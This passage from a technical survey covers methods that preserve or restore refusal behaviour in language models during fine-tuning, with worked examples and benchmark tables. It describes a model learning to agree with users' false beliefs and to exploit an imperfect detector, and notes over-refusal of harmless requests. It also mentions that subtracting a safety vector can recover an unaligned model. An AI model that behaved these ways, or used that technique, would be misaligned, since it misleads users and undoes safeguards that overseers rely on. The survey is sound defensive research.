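A merger can also add safety back to a model that later fine-tuning has weakened. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024) obtain a *safety vector* by training an additional model and taking a weight difference, and then add this vector to the weakened model:

θ = θ_ft + λ(θ_safe − θ_unsafe).

In the two-weight model, safety training followed by mathematics training ends at (0, 2.2), with 50% refusals and 90% correct answers. The safety vector, which is the difference between the safety-trained model and the original, is (2.2, 0). Adding all of it to the final weights restores refusals to 90% but lowers correct answers to 50%, and adding half of it gives 75% on both. Adding the full vector has the same side effect on mathematics as another safety stage would, because the vector also changes the mathematics answers. In a real model, the size of this side effect depends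 on how far the two tasks rely on the same combinations of weights.

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, interpolate between the weight changes from training on a specialist field and those from general alignment training. They report that the merged models were safer than the specialist ones and kept their usefulness in the field. A developer can apply this method after the specialist training has finished, without repeating the alignment training.

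Other methods try to reduce the side effects by changing fewer weights. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) use cosine similarity to compare the layers of a fine-tuned model with a standard for safe behaviour. If a layer deviates, they merge it with the corresponding layer of a safety-aligned model. The other layers keep their fine-tuned weights. They tested the method on chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2, with school mathematics among the fine-tuning tasks. Choosing layers this way works best if the damage is concentrated in a few of them. The evidence that useful training and safety training move weights in overlapping directions suggests that replacing a layer's harmful changes may also remove part of what it learned for the new task.

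The arithmetic also works in reverse. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting the safety vector from a safety-tuned model can recover an unaligned version. Anyone who has the weights of both the chat model and its base can compute such a vector without training data.

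## Methods that keep an earlier constraint in force

Adding a safety vector repairs a model after a later stage of fine-tuning has weakened an earlier constraint. Developers can also change the later stage so that it does less damage, or run safety training last. Each approach is meant to restore a condition that the exact theory requires and ordinary fine-tuning does not meet.

### Keeping the old objective active

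For two stages to reach the joint projection, the second must impose the old constraint as well as the new one. Joint training does this by using both kinds of data throughout. *Replay* is a cheaper approximation, in which developers store a few of the old examples and mix them into the later stage:

loss = loss on the new data + λ × loss on the stored safety examples.

In the two-weight model, adding the safety loss to the mathematics stage with any positive coefficient λ brings both tasks to 90% at convergence, because one setting of the weights fits both. If no setting fits both, the result is a compromise that depends on λ, and the refusal rate has no guaranteed minimum.

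Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat lost safety as ordinary forgetting and adapt methods from continual learning, the study of training on a sequence of tasks. One of these, *dark experience replay* (DER), stores the safety-trained model's next-token scores on each refusal. It then penalises squared differences from those scores, which preserves the model's whole next-token distribution on the stored texts, not just the refusal.

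Another method, A-GEM, uses the stored examples as a check. If the new task's gradient g has a negative dot product with the safety gradient s, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

g ← g − (g·s / s·s) s.

Alssum and colleagues write that this formally ensures the safety loss does not increase, but the guarantee holds only to first order. In the two-weight model, the safety gradient is zero once the safety stage has converged, so the check doesn't affect the first mathematics step. With a step size of 0.1, that step lowers refusals from 90% to 85%. A-GEM then blocks every further change to u, and training ends with 85% refusals and 90% correct answers.

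A third option is to add objectives one at a time without dropping any. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in reinforcement learning with 15 objectives, including ethical compliance, accuracy and creativity. A short trial run orders the objectives from hard to easy. Training adds the next objective when the scores on all active ones are close to their best so far in that stage, or when a time limit runs out. Objectives with low scores get more weight.

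All 15 objectives are active in the last stage. If that stage were solved exactly against a fixed reference model, it would reach the same optimum as joint training with the same weighting rule, so any benefit from the schedule must come from the path training takes.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average over 16 benchmark scores was 52.4 before training, 57.6 after joint training and 62.9 with STAGE. On Qwen3-0.6B, the averages were 32.8, 39.3 and 44.8. Much of STAGE's advantage over joint training comes from two scores based on OR-Bench, which tests for unnecessary refusals. Without them, STAGE leads joint training by 60.6 to 59.4 on Llama and trails by 40.3 to 40.7 on Qwen.

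The schedule also contributes less than the published averages suggest. Tong and colleagues report an average of 38.1 on Qwen for the adaptive weights alone, but the 16 scores in that row average 41.3. Measured from 41.3, the rules for when to add an objective contribute about one point, and the hard-to-easy order adds another 2.6.

When models were trained on one objective at a time, with each dropped before the next, their average scores fell to 6.6 for Qwen and 23.1 for Llama. On many tests where the untrained Qwen model scored about 50%, the sequential model scored below 10%, which suggests it had stopped giving usable answers, a much broader failure than losing the dropped objectives. Each result comes from a single run, and the team did not measure how much each objective declined after others were added, so the experiment does not show directly that early objectives survive.

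### Enforcing a minimum with a multiplier

Replay uses a fixed weight on safety, whereas *primal-dual* methods adjust the weight until the constraint holds. They maximise

E[r] − β D(π‖π_ref), subject to E[c] ≤ 0,

where c is a cost. To require at least 90% safe answers, let c be 0.9 for an unsafe answer and −0.1 for a safe one. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Train the model on the reward r − λc, with the multiplier λ fixed.
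2. Measure the average cost and set λ ← max(0, λ + ηE[c]), where η is a step size.

In the four-answer example, suppose the reward multiplies the weight of helpful answers by nine. With λ = 1, the cost term also multiplies the weight of safe answers by nine, leaving 83.6% of answers safe and 87.6% helpful. Safety is below its target, so λ rises until it settles at about 1.26, where 90% of answers are safe and 86.9% are helpful.

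This solution is itself an information projection. If π_r is the optimum for the reward alone, then

E[r] − β D(π‖π_ref) = constant − β D(π‖π_r),

so the best model that meets the constraint is the one nearest to π_r. An exact helpfulness reward stage followed by an exact safety target stage would reach the same model.

In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) carry out the first step with DPO. They train one model on helpfulness pairs and use its log-probabilities, relative to the reference model, in place of a reward model. They then train a second model on harmlessness pairs. The method requires two trained models instead of the usual three and fits on a single 96-gigabyte GPU. Beaver-v3, an earlier three-model system, scored better but needed eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

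The theorem guarantees that the excess cost shrinks as 1/√K over K rounds, apart from errors due to limited data and noisy cost estimates. It assumes that some model has an average cost strictly below the limit, and a model that refuses harmful requests would usually meet this condition. The guarantee covers a model picked at random from the K rounds, not the last one.

Most of Du and colleagues' experiments keep λ fixed, so they test a weighted objective rather than the enforcement of a limit. With λ = 3, the model scored 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness. A version that adjusts λ scored −3.0 and −10.0 with the same scoring models, at the limit they chose. These figures are hard to reconcile with their statement that adjusting λ significantly improved performance. The results were also very sensitive to the limit, since tightening it from 1.5 to 1.4 raised harmlessness from −4.5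 to 2.5 and lowered helpfulness from −4.3 to −12.3.

Part of the difficulty may be that each update changes the problem the other is solving, so the model and the multiplier can circle the solution. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show that in a simple linear case the distance from the solution grows at every step. The average over all steps can still converge, but developers deploy the model from the last step.

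Li, Ju and Shroff extrapolate the gradient for the multiplier, replacing the gradient gₜ at step t with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. They prove that the final model converges to the solution when optimisation over distributions is exact, and that it reaches a neighbourhood of the solution for networks. On a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, the corrected method met the safety constraint, while the standard method ended with worse safety. They chose large steps to make the standard method unstable, so the experiment does not show how much the correction helps at ordinary settings.

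### A worked case: sycophancy

In some cases the multiplier has a formula. Shapira and colleagues require that reward training should not make a model agree with users' false beliefs more often than it did before. They project the reward-trained model onto this constraint. The result is what the same training would give if every agreeing answer earned λ less reward, with

λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀)).

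Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over its correcting answers. Suppose the model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and m₁ is three times m₀. Reward training alone would raise agreement to 56%. At β = 0.455, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of agreeing answers returns agreement to 30%. Within each group of answers, the model keeps the preferences it learned from the reward.

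If the reward already favours correcting a false belief over agreeing with it, the penalty λ is zero and training proceeds unchanged. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, agreement earned a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. The single penalty limits average agreement but allows agreement to rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

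They did not train a model with the correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing the best of several answers. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a model trained against an imperfect one can learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Anchoring to the safety-trained model

If a fine-tuned model has a small KL divergence from the earlier model on harmful prompts, its refusal rate on those prompts cannot fall far. Anchoring methods therefore penalise departure from the safety-trained model. They differ in which prompts and which parts of the answer they protect.

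Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, cite earlier findings that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A token-wise method from 2024 uses this fact. For each token yₜ in the new data, it replaces the usual loss with

−(2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log( π(yₜ)/π_safe(yₜ) ) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and π_safe is the safety-trained model. The gradient is the usual one multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more probable than it was under π_safe. The original experiments set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's probability has risen tenfold, the weight is 0.02 at βₜ = 2 but 0.89 at βₜ = 0.1. Learning nearly stops in the opening of the answer and continues in the rest.

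In those experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate after training on the SAMSum dialogues was 3.2% with the constraint and 23.4% without it. After training on 100 harmful pairs, the rate was 4.6% with the constraint and 88.9% without it. The constraint lowered summary quality on SAMSum by 1.6 points. On school mathematics, it lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%, although ordinary training had raised attack success to only 3.3%.

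*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies stronger regularisation to the tokens that matter for safety and leaves the others mostly free to fit the new task. It reports that a uniform KL penalty does not work well when the new data are harmful. If the penalty is too weak, the model becomes less confident in the safety tokens, and its behaviour deteriorates.

*Learning without Forgetting* (LwF) needs no safety data because it penalises changes in the model's last hidden states on the customer's prompts. Like a KL penalty on those prompts, it does not guarantee that the model will respond to harmful requests as it did before.

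### Protecting directions in weight space

Separate prompts would not interfere if the later updates left the earlier answers unchanged. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) tries to achieve this by penalising changes to important weights:

loss = loss on the new data + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²,

where Fᵢ is the Fisher matrix's diagonal entry for weight i, computed on safety data. In the two-weight model, only u affects refusals, so EWC penalises changes to u and leaves v free. At convergence, any positive λ gives 90% on both tasks.

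Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is less convenient for large models. Its diagonal approximation of the Fisher information matrix, F, ignores combinations of weights, as it does in merging, so EWC may block harmless changes. The penalty can also be weakest where safety training was most successful, because F contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal. This factor falls from 0.25 when the model refuses 50% of the time to about 0.01 when it refuses 99% of the time.

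*Null-space projection* restricts the weight updates directly. Let the columns of X be the inputs that a layer with weights W receives on harmful prompts. An update ΔW leaves the layer's outputs for these inputs unchanged if ΔW X = 0. The method finds the directions in which XXᵀ is zero or nearly zero, builds the matrix Π that projects onto them, and replaces every update ΔW with ΔWΠ. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) computes Π once, on the safety-trained model, and uses it throughout fine-tuning, with negligible overhead. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) combines a similar projection with freezing the weight components most relevant to safety.

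If every trained layer's update stayed exactly within the null space of that layer's inputs from the stored texts, the model's outputs on those texts would not change, because each layer would pass the same values to the next. But a large set of texts may leave no exact null space, so developers have to treat small values as zero, and the resulting error can grow with the size of the update. New harmful requests also produce layer inputs that the stored texts do not cover.

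The curvature account leads to a different objection to subspaces computed from the Fisher matrix. Springer and colleagues point out that this matrix changes as the weights move, so the sensitive directions rotate and a subspace fixed at the start gradually stops matching them. For example, suppose the log-odds of a refusal are 2.2 + u − v²/2, and the later stage raises v from 0 to 2. Refusals are sensitive only to u at the start, but even if changes to u are blocked throughout, the refusal rate falls from 90% to 55%. Recomputing the sensitive direction once, at v = 1, would leave the rate at 77%, and recomputing it continuously would keep it at 90%.

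Guo, Wu and Yiu use the idea of updating the subspace. Their method has four main steps:

1. Compute the Fisher matrix on 500 safety examples and keep the directions that account for 90% of its total.
2. During training, remove all or most of the task gradient along those directions.
3. After each new subject area, compute the directions again, merge them with the old ones and keep the strongest.
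4. Test refusals on 200 harmful prompts, and replay safety data for a few hundred steps if the rate has fallen by more than 5%.

One method adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous stage's model on safety prompts. It was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was trained on medicine, then law, then code, all with harmless data. The safety score averages measures of refusal, truthfulness and freedom from social bias.

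| Method | Safety score | Accuracy on the new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeGrad removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with safety. Safe LoRA, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe it, takes the weight difference between an aligned and an unaligned model and projects updates onto it if they are too dissimilar from it. It therefore keeps movement along the alignment directions, whereas SafeAnchor removes movement along the directions it identifies as sensitive. Ponkshe and colleagues found that alignment directions also make harmful training more effective, which gives some reason to doubt Safe LoRA.

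SafeAnchor adds moderate overhead. Finding the directions takes about 12 minutes per subject, and each training step takes 18% longer. Replay was necessary after only three of the 15 training stages. The comparison shows that the full method works well, but not how much updating the subspace contributes. The subspace stays fixed within each subject, so the objection still applies to long stages.

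### Running safety training last

A final safety stage repairs the damage from earlier stages, and it can be short. Ten safety examples were enough for the model that Guo, Chen and colleagues had trained briefly on harmless data. But even in exact theory, a stage with a safety target reduces helpfulness when it follows a helpfulness reward, from 93.1% to 86.9% in the four-answer example.

The cost can be much larger in practice. In Plaut's experiments with agents, it was more than a quarter of the helpfulness score.

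Replaying other data during the safety stage can limit the loss of other abilities. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft finished training its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 with light reinforcement learning on safety, unnecessary refusals and style, keeping some science and coding data to preserve reasoning.

Their own experiments measure capabilities, not safety, but show why the mixture matters. Training a model to use an online shop had reduced its accuracy on search questions from 45.2% to 14.6%. Distillation from the earlier search model restored search accuracy to 48.4%, but the success rate on retail tasks fell from 34.0% to 15.8%. A later distillation used the models saved after each of four stages as teachers, with equal numbers of prompts from each. It raised search accuracy from 33.5% to 45.2% and lowered retail success only from 29.6% to 27.7%.

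Null-space projection can also protect general abilities from safety training. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) projects the gradients of safety training so that they leave the layers' outputs on general tasks unchanged, and argues that the safety objective still improves. The computation grows with the cube of the layer's width.

### The methods under one protocol

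Alssum and colleagues compared many of these methods in the same setting. They trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests that look harmful, then trained it further on mathematics, film-review sentiment or code. Replay methods could use safety examples equal to 5% of the new data. They averaged the attack success rate over three benchmarks, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

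The comparison includes four other methods. Refresh Learning takes a small unlearning step before each update on a mixture of new and stored data. MagMax merges the safety and task models by keeping the larger change to each weight. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the new data. Lisa alternates between safety and task training, much like cyclic projection.

| Method | Harmless mathematics: attack success | Harmless mathematics: accuracy | Harmless code: attack success | Harmless code: accuracy | Mathematics with 10% harmful data: attack success |
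|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% | 76.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% | 2.3% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% | 16.6% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% | – |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% | 2.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% | – |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% | – |
| Lisa | 0% | 19.6% | – | – | 1.8% |
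| SafeInstr | – | – | – | – | 5.8% |
| Safe LoRA | – | – | – | – | 24.4% |

The results for Refresh Learning, EWC and MagMax cover harmless data only. On such data, the three replay methods in the first rows nearly eliminated successful attacks. They reduced mathematics accuracy by about as much as the sampling error for 500 test problems. EWC protected safety poorly during mathematics training and more than halved the accuracy gained on code, so its penalty was too weak for mathematics and apparently too strong for code.

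When the new data include harmful examples, methods that replay old behaviour, such as DER, resist attacks better than methods that only avoid conflict with it, such as A-GEM. A-GEM's attack success rate rose to 16.6%, while DER's stayed at 2.3% and reached only 4.8% when 30% of the data were harmful. With 50 stored examples, equal to 1% of the new data, DER's rate was 3.5%. On Mistral-7B its rate was higher, at 7.1%, but it reduced mathematics accuracy by less than two points.

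The LwF results warrant caution. LwF's attack success rates with 10% harmful data are identical to those with harmless data on all three tasks, which may be a copying error. With 20% harmful data, its rate on mathematics jumped to 55.6%.

Models trained with replay also refused more harmless requests than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning, a problem that attack success rates don't measure. After mathematics training with 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful and the Lisa model 18.0%, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues give no figure for the model before this stage, so replay may have preserved excessive caution instead of adding it.

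Replay looked much weaker in the SafeAnchor experiments, where the safety score fell from 91.4 to 64.8 even with 10% safety data mixed in. Those experiments ran three stages instead of one and used a broader score. They also started from a released chat model and replayed examples from a public collection, while Alssum and colleagues replayed data from the model's own safety stage. A customer who fine-tunes a released model usually has only public safety data to replay.
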